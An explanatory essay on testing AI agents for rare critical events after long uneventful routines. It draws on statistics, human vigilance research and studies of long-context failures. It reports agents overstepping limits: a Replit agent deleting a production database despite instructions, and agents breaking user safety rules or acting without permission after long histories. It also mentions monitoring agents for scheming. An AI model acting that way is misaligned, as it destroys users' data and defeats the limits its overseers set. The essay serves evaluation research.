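# Testing AI agents on rare critical events in long, uneventful deployments

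## Why do ordinary tests say little about rare critical events?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a repeated loop, with little or no human input between steps. Companies use agents to write software, look after servers and answer customers. Most of this work is routine, and most mistakes do little harm. But occasionally an agent faces a critical event, a rare, sudden situation in which its next decisions largely determine whether serious harm follows. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several real failures of agents that had looked capable in internal assessments. In one of them, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

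In a hypothetical deployment, an operations agent runs the backups for a company's servers. Every hour it copies the databases, checks that a new file exists, deletes the oldest copy to free space and writes a line in a log. About once in 10,000 hours, a backup is corrupted. The file is roughly the right size but can't be used to restore a database. If the agent carries on as usual, its hourly deletions eventually remove the last good copy, but the company loses nothing if the agent stops deleting and calls an engineer.

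An episode is one continuous run of an agent, from start to end, in a test or in real use. The context is the text the model can take into account at a given step, including the record of its earlier actions. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls when it runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. This matters for the backup agent because, after three weeks, the harness largely determines how much of the record of those weeks remains in the model's context.

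The base rate is how often critical events occur per hour, step or episode of real use. Here it is one per 10,000 hours. A miss is a critical event that the agent fails to notice or act on. A false alarm is an emergency response when there is no critical event.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose the company tests the agent in a hundred episodes of ten hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. Testers should expect 0.1 corrupted backups in that time. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, and in that case the agent never has an opportunity to fail in the way that matters.

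A hundred episodes is a respectable number by current standards. Anthropic, an AI company, advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is sensible early on, when each change to an agent has a large effect. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from one benchmark and 26 from another, and ran each task five times. Seeing thirty corrupted backups would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of one agent working around the clock. Real use reaches such totals quickly, since a firm running a thousand copies of the agent would encounter a corrupted backup every ten hours on average.

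After *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p* the left side is close to −*np*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

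Nobody knows where the rule originated, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was valid for *n* above 30.

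For the backup agent, a hundred clean episodes give an upper bound of 3 per cent on the failure rate per episode. A ten-hour episode has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a corrupted backup, so even the worst possible agent, which mishandles every corrupted backup, fails in only 0.1 per cent of episodes. The upper bound is thirty times that rate, so the test cannot distinguish the worst agent from a perfect one.

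Even with many runs, how much we learn from finding no failures depends on how thoroughly we looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to tests of AI agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months, and that no real conversation had triggered the highest alert level, which is meant for grave misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. For 30 million independent runs, the rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below one in ten million. The rate of misbehaviour could be higher, because a run that the monitor misjudged counts as clean. The total also does not show how many runs gave an agent a realistic opportunity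 for serious misbehaviour.

A more refined method, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It sets out when a developer may stop looking for new kinds of failure. The developer runs the system on independent draws from real use, notes each new kind of failure, and after every run computes an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal another. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can end as soon as the bound falls below a chosen tolerance. But with a tolerance of 1 per cent, for example, a developer could correctly stop without having seen the corrupted backup, which occurs in one episode in a thousand. The basic method counts new kinds of failure without weighing them by the damage they do.

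### Two kinds of rarity

Harm can be rare for two quite different reasons, and a low overall failure rate hides which of them is at work.

Harm can be rare because the situation that leads to it is rare, or because the agent rarely fails in a common situation. If a backup is corrupted once in 10,000 hours and the agent mishandles half of these cases, it causes harm once in 20,000 hours on average. Another agent might handle every corrupted backup correctly but make one deletion an hour and, once in 20,000 deletions, pick the wrong file and destroy the newest copy. It causes harm at the same rate.

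If a tester deliberately sets up thirty corrupted backups, the agent that handles them badly will fail about fifteen times. But thirty ordinary deletions have only a 0.15 per cent chance of exposing even one error by the agent that sometimes picks the wrong file. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study this second kind of failure, in which the input stays fixed and chance variation in the model's output causes the harm. If the probability of the bad output is μ, a tester needs about 1/μ ordinary runs to see it once, and the events in their experiments were as rare as one in a billion. They argue that even such odds matter when a billion people may be running agents at the same time. Repeating ordinary runs is impractical at that level. The remedy is rare-event simulation, which makes rare outcomes frequent in a test and then corrects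 the estimated probability to account for the change.

When Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, the repeats measure how much an agent's behaviour varies in one situation, but they add no new situations. Someone who is worried about unusual situations and applies the rule of three to 165 tasks run five times each should therefore use 165 for *n*, not 825.

Some dangers are rare in both ways, and those are the hardest to measure. But for an agent that works for weeks and then faces a sudden decision, it makes sense to start with the rare situation, because nobody knows how the agent will handle it and a tester can create it at will.

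### Splitting the rate of harm

Both cases fit one formula:

rate of harm = rate of critical events × probability of mishandling one, given the routine that preceded it.

Safety engineers have long used a version of this calculation for equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown valve. They call each occasion when the equipment has to act a demand. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the frequency of hazardous events by multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand. King gives an example in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, where a plant's safety system faces a demand once in ten years. The system breaks down once in 25 years and is tested every year, so it has an average 2 per cent chance of being broken when a demand comes. Multiplying the demand rate by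 that probability gives one hazardous event in 500 years.

King also shows that the multiplication works only when demands are rare. At a hundred demands a year, it would give two hazardous events a year from a device that breaks only once in 25 years, which is absurd.

The two factors need different kinds of evidence. How often backups come out corrupted depends mainly on disks, networks and software, and hardly at all on which model is in charge, so the company can estimate it from its own incident logs without running the agent. For agents in general, such figures are scarce and rough. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that about 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. This figure suggests where to start looking, but it is far from a base rate of critical events, because a model did the classifying and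 the category includes actions as mild as emailing a customer.

The probability of mishandling, by contrast, is a property of the agent, and logs of quiet weeks provide almost no evidence about it. The tester therefore has to stage the events instead of waiting for them, and can use the rule of three to calculate how many to stage. The table uses the four safety integrity levels that King cites from the international standard for such equipment. Each level sets a maximum probability of failure on demand.

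| Integrity level | Failure on demand must stay below | Staged events needed, all handled correctly | Hours of waiting for as many natural events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 million |

The lower levels are within reach of a well-funded test team, provided that it stages the events. No team will get there by waiting.

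### What an average leaves out

An average success rate combines the two factors and also includes a large amount of routine work. If an agent completes 95 per cent of its ordinary episodes, chance alone can move the rate measured over a hundred episodes by about two percentage points either way. Handling every corrupted backup instead of none would raise the rate by only a tenth of a point.

Even when failures are weighted by severity, an agent that fails at every rare critical event can score well on average. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. The worst violations have a severity of 1. If one episode in a thousand involves a corrupted backup, an agent that mishandles every one, with the worst possible severity, would still score 0.999. They leave safety out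 of their overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon", and they report severity separately, averaged over the runs that contained a violation. This separate figure is useful because severity is hard to see from the combined score. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes their current results, the second-placed agent broke a constraint in about 6 per cent of runs, and those violations averaged more than halfway up the severity scale, yet its combined safety score is 0.97. For the backup agent, however, a hundred test episodes would most likely contain no violation, leaving no severity to average.

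Even when the event does occur during a test, a grader that looks only at results may record a success. For example, a corrupted backup can leave a file of the expected size in the expected folder. Such a grader can also easily miss how the agent reached the result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) adds a useful check called exposure, the share of runs in which a planted cue reaches the agent. If the harness never passes on the warning about the backup, the run tests only the harness and not the model's judgement.

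### Why a staged emergency is not enough

A test that starts with the corrupted backup is easy to run and measures whether the agent can handle the problem when it appears immediately. But the formula uses the probability that the agent mishandles the event *given the routine that preceded it*, which this test can't measure because it includes no preceding routine.

In the short test, the context holds a set of instructions and one strange backup, which is obviously what is being tested. In week three of real use, the context holds hundreds of log lines reporting success, or the harness's summary of them, and the bad file looks much like the others. An agent can fail by not noticing the file or by noticing it and handling it badly, and the short test checks only the handling. Also, if every test episode contains an emergency, an agent that calls an engineer at every opportunity gets full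 marks. Its false alarms would show up only in episodes where nothing goes wrong.

The engineers' version of the formula already allows for this. Lundteigen and Rausand define the probability of failure on demand as an average over the time since the last test, because a fault in idle equipment can stay hidden until someone needs the equipment. A valve that worked on the day of its test is slightly less likely to work eleven months later. Inspectors therefore test the installed valve, in whatever state it has reached, rather than a new one from the same factory. Testing an agent that starts with an empty context is rather like testing the new valve. The comparison is imperfect because the valve itself corrodes, whereas an agent's context changes while it works but its model's weights do not.

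The inputs in Li and colleagues' method also include the preceding text and the state of the environment, and the basic version requires these inputs to be independent draws from real use. For the backup agent, such a draw would usually come from the middle of a long run. Records of such runs are hard to find. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work by its coding agent lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded roughly 45 minutes. For its customers' agents, the company could examine only individual tool calls, without the sequence that led up to them.

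How far a short test misleads depends on how much a long routine changes the agent's reactions, which the short test cannot measure. Suppose the agent mishandles 2 per cent of corrupted backups when they open an episode and 20 per cent when they come after three weeks of routine. The short test then predicts one disaster in 500,000 hours, but the company gets one in 50,000. If the two percentages are equal, the short test is adequate and the long one wastes money. Thirty staged events, each after three weeks of real-time routine, would take about 15,000 hours of agent time. That is a twentieth of the 300,000 hours it would take to wait for thirty events to occur naturally, but far more than thirty short episodes would take.

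## Do people notice less as an uneventful watch goes on?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how a long, dull routine changes a person's response to a rare signal. They developed a way to measure these changes but still disagree about how to interpret the measurements. We can't infer from their experiments how a language model will behave.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked for research on radar operators who had to watch their screens for hours. The psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test for this, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, it made a double step, which the observer had to report. Some observers watched for one hour and others for two.

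After the first half hour, observers missed noticeably more double steps, and their performance did not recover during the watch. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to a volume from the National Academies Press. This decline in detecting rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. Its size varies, as shown by curves from three laboratories reproduced in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research. One curve falls from about 85 to 75 per cent of signals detected, and the other two fall from roughly 70 to just above 50 per cent.

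Mackworth also found that a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. In another condition, observers waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply once it came. Telling a third group in advance to expect more signals when a simulated aircraft entered a danger zone made no difference. The telephone result suggests that the observers could still see the double steps well enough, so exhaustion alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

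### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer may report fewer signals because they have become harder to tell from ordinary events, or because the observer now wants more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s, distinguishes these two causes.

The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The evidence follows a bell curve for both ordinary events and signals, with the same spread but a higher average for signals, and the two curves overlap. The observer picks a cutoff and raises an alarm whenever the evidence exceeds it.

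Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A tester can calculate both from the hit rate *H* (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of ordinary events reported as signals):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

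Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to raise an alarm.

Suppose that in the first half hour an observer detects 90 per cent of signals and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary events. Then z(*H*) is 1.28 and z(*F*) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. An hour later, hits have fallen to 75 per cent and false alarms to 1.2 per cent, so z(*H*) is 0.67 and z(*F*) is −2.26. Sensitivity is still 2.93, but c has risen to 0.79. The observer misses two and a half times as many signals as before but distinguishes them from ordinary events just as well. Someone who recorded only the hits would conclude that the observer's ability had declined.

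### Sixty years of disagreement

The first researchers to apply this theory to long watches disagreed. In two 1963 papers described by Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers' criteria became stricter while their sensitivity held steady, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reported that criteria consistently became stricter and that this often accounted for the whole decrement. Raja Parasuraman traced the drops in sensitivity to tasks where events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone.

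A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of this decline could be an artefact of the small number of false alarms.

Growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are too rare to measure. For example, an observer might start with 90 per cent hits and one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary events, then grow more cautious without losing sensitivity. By the time hits fall to 75 per cent, false alarms should have fallen to about one in 9,000. But if each half of the watch contains only 1,000 ordinary events, the tester can't measure that drop. If the tester enters a rate of one in 1,000 for both halves, d′ appears to fall from 4.4 to 3.8, although only the criterion has changed. Testers can make the same error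 with a careful AI agent if they run only a small number of no-event episodes, in which the critical event never comes.

False-alarm rates near zero can make sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, appear to fall when it hasn't. To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and included some animals without four legs, which drew false alarms. When only these animals and the real targets were compared, people's criterion for reporting a target shifted during the watch, but their sensitivity did not change. Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false-alarm rates can produce spurious losses, but they consider it unwarranted to rule out sensitivity loss for all kinds of watch.

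People may also miss signals because their attention lapses. An observer who is daydreaming responds without regard to the evidence, which is different from having a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity. Hit and false-alarm rates can't separate all these causes, because two numbers are too few to estimate three or four quantities. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, therefore varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people said yes at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses keep it from reaching 100 per cent even for obvious signals. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

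Klein and Feltmate report, however, that when another group applied the method to a large existing data set, it found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. In a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had participants judge every image in a stream as short or long, which let the experimenters count missing responses separately. The criterion became stricter over time, and sensitivity did not change measurably. Missing responses also increased, but they did not cause the shift in criterion. Still, someone whose mind has wandered could keep pressing the usual key for "short", which would look like a stricter criterion.

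The criterion shift is the best supported of the three explanations. One reason may be that people learn how rare the signals are. In 1978, Craig reanalysed 30 studies and found that observers tend to report more signals than there are at first, then cut back until they report roughly as many as there are. If so, part of the decrement comes from people correcting expectations that were too high at the start.

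### Watching numbers instead of lights

Most of this research used flashes, tones and shapes. An agent reads text and numbers, and the evidence that people notice less over time on tasks of that kind is weaker and much less consistent.

In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, for 12 minutes, a new screen showed them four three-digit readings of network activity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, but both varied too much for people to tell them apart reliably from a single number. A fifth of the screens showed malicious activity. Among the 180 people analysed, hit and false alarm rates each fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, which was too small to be a clear change.

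These totals held steady, but in the researchers' model there were small changes that partly cancelled out. The estimated share of screens on which people had lapsed rose from 5 to 7 per cent, while on the other screens people estimated the average reading slightly more accurately. Their cutoff did not change, possibly because the instructions had given them a number, 500, to remember. If so, an explicit written threshold might also keep an agent's cutoff from drifting, though nobody has shown this in people by comparing the same task with and without one.

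Other experiments with digits had very different results. Gyles and colleagues cite one by Claypoole and colleagues in which the hit rate dropped by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. In a 1984 study by Warm and colleagues, detections fell over time under a simple rule and rose under a more complicated one. The cybersecurity task is a weak test for rare events because signals made up 20 per cent of its events, compared with 2 per cent or less in the Claypoole experiment.

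### When the target itself is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this effect is separate from that of time on watch. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target in an artificial baggage-screening task from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a screening image stays in view until the searcher moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The backup agent's situation is closer to screening, since a corrupted file stays in its folder for as long as the agent chooses to inspect it.

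The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workflow, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same hundred cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

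People may miss even more when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a luggage-search game. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared. This is relevant to agents because "critical event" covers many kinds of trouble, each rarer than critical events as a whole.

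*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. There was no detectable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

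Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn to expect none. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect is smaller in workplaces, where people seldom learn at once whether they were right, than in laboratory studies with constant feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people have even shifted the other way, including more borderline cases in a category as clear ones became scarce.

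When targets are rare, people search differently as well as adopting a stricter criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that they look at fewer objects in each image. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that they also speed up, and that many of their misses are hasty responses which they correct if given the chance.

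In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people, after a quarter of their searches, whether they had been thinking about something else. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, rarity explained little more about who missed targets, although the researchers still expect it to have some direct effect. The apparent conflict with the meta-analysis may arise because the experiment gave no feedback and its rare targets appeared in 10 per cent of searches. The criterion should shift less under both conditions.

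### How cautious should an observer be?

Becoming reluctant to report rare events isn't necessarily a mistake. Let *p* be the base rate per decision. Let *C*~miss~ be the cost of a miss and *C*~fa~ the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct responses cost nothing. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of raising it. That is the case when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a critical event as from an ordinary one, where

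β\* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C*~fa~ / *C*~miss~]

With the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is d′ multiplied by the distance of the evidence from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

c\* = ln β\* / d′

The backup agent makes one decision an hour, so *p* is 1 in 10,000. Suppose its sensitivity is 2.93, the same as the observer's in the earlier example. Its best possible performance then depends on how many unnecessary calls to an engineer the company would accept to prevent one lost database.

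| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion c\* | Corrupted backups missed | False alarms per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 95% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.57 | 54% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 25% | 122 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 7% | 715 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the ideal agent ignores nearly every corrupted backup. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best criterion is 0.79, which is where the observer in the example ended up after an hour. So whether that observer's growing caution was a failure depends entirely on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The table also shows the value of higher sensitivity, because at 2.93 even the best criterion leaves the company with either many misses or many needless calls.

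The formula implies that an agent can behave very differently in a test than in real use. If half of the test cases are emergencies, *p* is 0.5, and with a cost ratio of 1,000 the best criterion falls from 0.79 in real use to −2.36 in the test. An agent that knew this and adjusted its criterion perfectly would catch almost every corrupted backup in the test, but would also raise the alarm on 81 per cent of the good ones. In real use, the same agent with the same sensitivity would miss a quarter of the corrupted backups.

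### Supervising a machine that usually works

People increasingly watch automated systems instead of raw signals, and they tend to stop checking a system that is reliable. Researchers call this complacency. In a flight-simulation experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants flew and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They were also supposed to notice when the system failed. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability.

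In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, at least when they also had other tasks to do. Gyles and colleagues cite this work as an example of the vigilance decrement in a naturalistic task. It is also the closest human parallel to a single critical event after a long routine, although 30 minutes is short.

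*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) recommends that automation do the continuous monitoring and people interpret what it finds. Its examples include patient monitors that track vital signs and instruments on ships' bridges. These devices apply the same fixed rule in the thousandth hour as in the first. A language model that reads its own log is not guaranteed to be that consistent, and the person supervising it is as prone to complacency as the people in the flight simulator.

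### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airports try to counteract the rarity of real threats with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying either that the threat they reported was artificial or that they missed one. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport can measure each screener's detection rate.

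Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to establish whether the practice helps screeners find them. The nearest evidence comes from laboratories. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection was placing short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between blocks of rare targets without feedback, and false alarms rose as well. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

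These results suggest that artificial threats make people more willing to raise an alarm but no better at recognising a threat. That can still be worthwhile when a miss does thousands of times more harm than a false alarm.

The case for using inserted threats to measure miss rates is stronger. Evans and colleagues learned how often radiologists missed cancers in ordinary work only because they hid known cases in it, rarely enough not to change the radiologists' expectations. A test that relied on the session full of cancers would have underestimated the miss rate by more than half. An airport that inserts threats often and announces each one afterwards changes the expectations it is trying to measure.

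### What could carry over to software

Some of these findings depend on having a body. Sharpe and Tyndall trace lapses to brain rhythms, shifting levels of chemical messengers and the need for sleep, which causes microsleeps even in people who are awake. Klein and Feltmate report that rats and jumping spiders also detect less as a watch goes on, and that caffeine helps both. But dolphins kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time. There is no reason to expect a language model to tire after half an hour, benefit from a rest or get bored between hourly backups.

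The effects of expectation depend on what the observer has seen, not on how tired the observer is. The formula for the best criterion applies to any detector, biological or not. An agent whose context holds three weeks of successful backups has good evidence that corrupted ones are rare, so it may require more evidence of a problem before it wakes an engineer. It may also run fewer checks on each file, as human searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare. It would take experiments on language models to find out whether they do either after a long routine.

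Agents could also have something like lapses, though for a different reason than people. If the harness cuts a warning out of the log before the model sees it, the agent's response won't depend on the evidence, just as a daydreamer's doesn't. McCarley and Yamani's method could help distinguish these possibilities. A tester would damage backups to different degrees, from a few wrong bytes to an empty file, and plot how often the agent calls for help at each level, once at the start of an episode and once after weeks of routine. Growing caution would shift the second curve sideways. If the agent sometimes missed even the empty file, caution would be an unlikely explanation, and the tester would check the harness first.

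## Do AI agents handle a critical event worse after a long routine?

A language model doesn't get tired, so if the backup agent handles a corrupted file worse in week three than in its first hour, the cause must be the text in its context.

After three weeks, the text the agent reads has changed in ways that could matter. The instruction to call an engineer may be one sentence in a very long log. The harness may have replaced the log with a summary that omits the instruction. Or the instruction may still be there alongside 500 examples of the agent deleting the oldest copy, and language models tend to continue patterns. Researchers have shown each of these effects in some models, and the evidence is strongest for lost instructions. They have largely not tested whether weeks of uneventful work lead a capable model to mishandle a rare event.

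### A growing record

To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a model calculates weights for the tokens that came before. The weights in each calculation add up to one, so each new token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose a key word in the instruction counts for a hundred times as much as a word of routine log. With 1,000 words of log, the key word gets 9 per cent of the total weight (100/1,100). With 100,000 words, it gets 0.1 per cent. But a model runs many such calculations in parallel and can learn to weight an important word far more heavily, so this dilution doesn't have to cause errors.

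In practice, AI agents often seem to handle a critical event worse after a long routine. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models on simple tasks that stayed equally difficult as the input grew. In several tasks, the researchers hid a sentence at one of eleven positions in a text of one of eight lengths, then asked a question that the sentence answered. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, even though the better models answered the same questions well in short texts. Adding one misleading sentence on the same topic lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

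A corrupted backup in a log full of good ones looks like one of the harder cases because it blends in, but Chroma's results on blending in are mixed. When the hidden sentence matched the topic of the surrounding text, models did worse in a collection of essays but hardly any worse in a collection of scientific papers. Chroma also asked the models a direct question each time, whereas a backup agent has to notice an odd file without being asked about it.

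In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests with harmless counterparts. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, they put random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast, which nominally accepts 2 million tokens, deteriorated sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding and scored zero at 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points.

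The effect of padding on refusals of harmful requests varied by model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of requests without padding and about 40 per cent at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 per cent without padding and far fewer at 200,000 tokens. Its final rate is about 10 per cent in the paper's abstract but half the original rate in the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high from the start and did not fall. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

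These losses may overstate the danger for an agent with a long work history. Such a history comes before the current task, and performance declined more slowly when the padding was also placed before the task. Ordinary prose hurt GPT-4.1-nano less than random tokens did. But the model did worst with padding of other task descriptions, which is probably the closest match to an agent's real history.

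Models that read long records of agents' work also miss a harmful action more often when it follows a large amount of harmless activity.

### Rules that are still there

An agent can overlook a rule that is still in its context. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 scenarios in which a user sets a task with a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email. The user then talks about other things and later tells the agent to resume. The researchers varied the length of the conversation before the user returned to the task and, separately, whether the user then repeated the rule. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

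| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

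For GPT-5.5, a long history did no measurable harm if the user repeated the rule. Violations became common only when the agent had to find the rule in the earlier conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, was the clear exception.

Shen and colleagues also use a stricter measure called GHOST. It counts only matched pairs in which the agent completed the task safely with the rule repeated and unsafely without it. GPT-5.5 did this in 11.5 per cent of pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.4 to 17.1.

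The "long" histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns. That is very short by current standards, so a lack of room in the context window can't explain the result. The number of turns or changes of subject may matter more than the number of words.

Even a modest failure rate can make a violation likely over a long deployment. If the agent breaks the rule with a probability of at least ε at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 10 per cent, the chance over twenty opportunities is at least about 88 per cent. This holds only if the risk never falls below ε, which it will if someone keeps reminding the agent of the rule.

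Shen and colleagues cite several real incidents as related failures, including the Replit database deletion, a 2025 report that two coding tools had wiped out users' data, and a Meta AI security researcher's February 2026 account of an agent running amok in her inbox. These cases show that the damage is real, but they don't show that an overlooked rule caused all of it.

### Instructions lost in a summary

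A context has a maximum size, so the backup agent's harness will eventually have to shorten the record. Most harnesses for coding agents use a model to summarise the work so far, then discard the original and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

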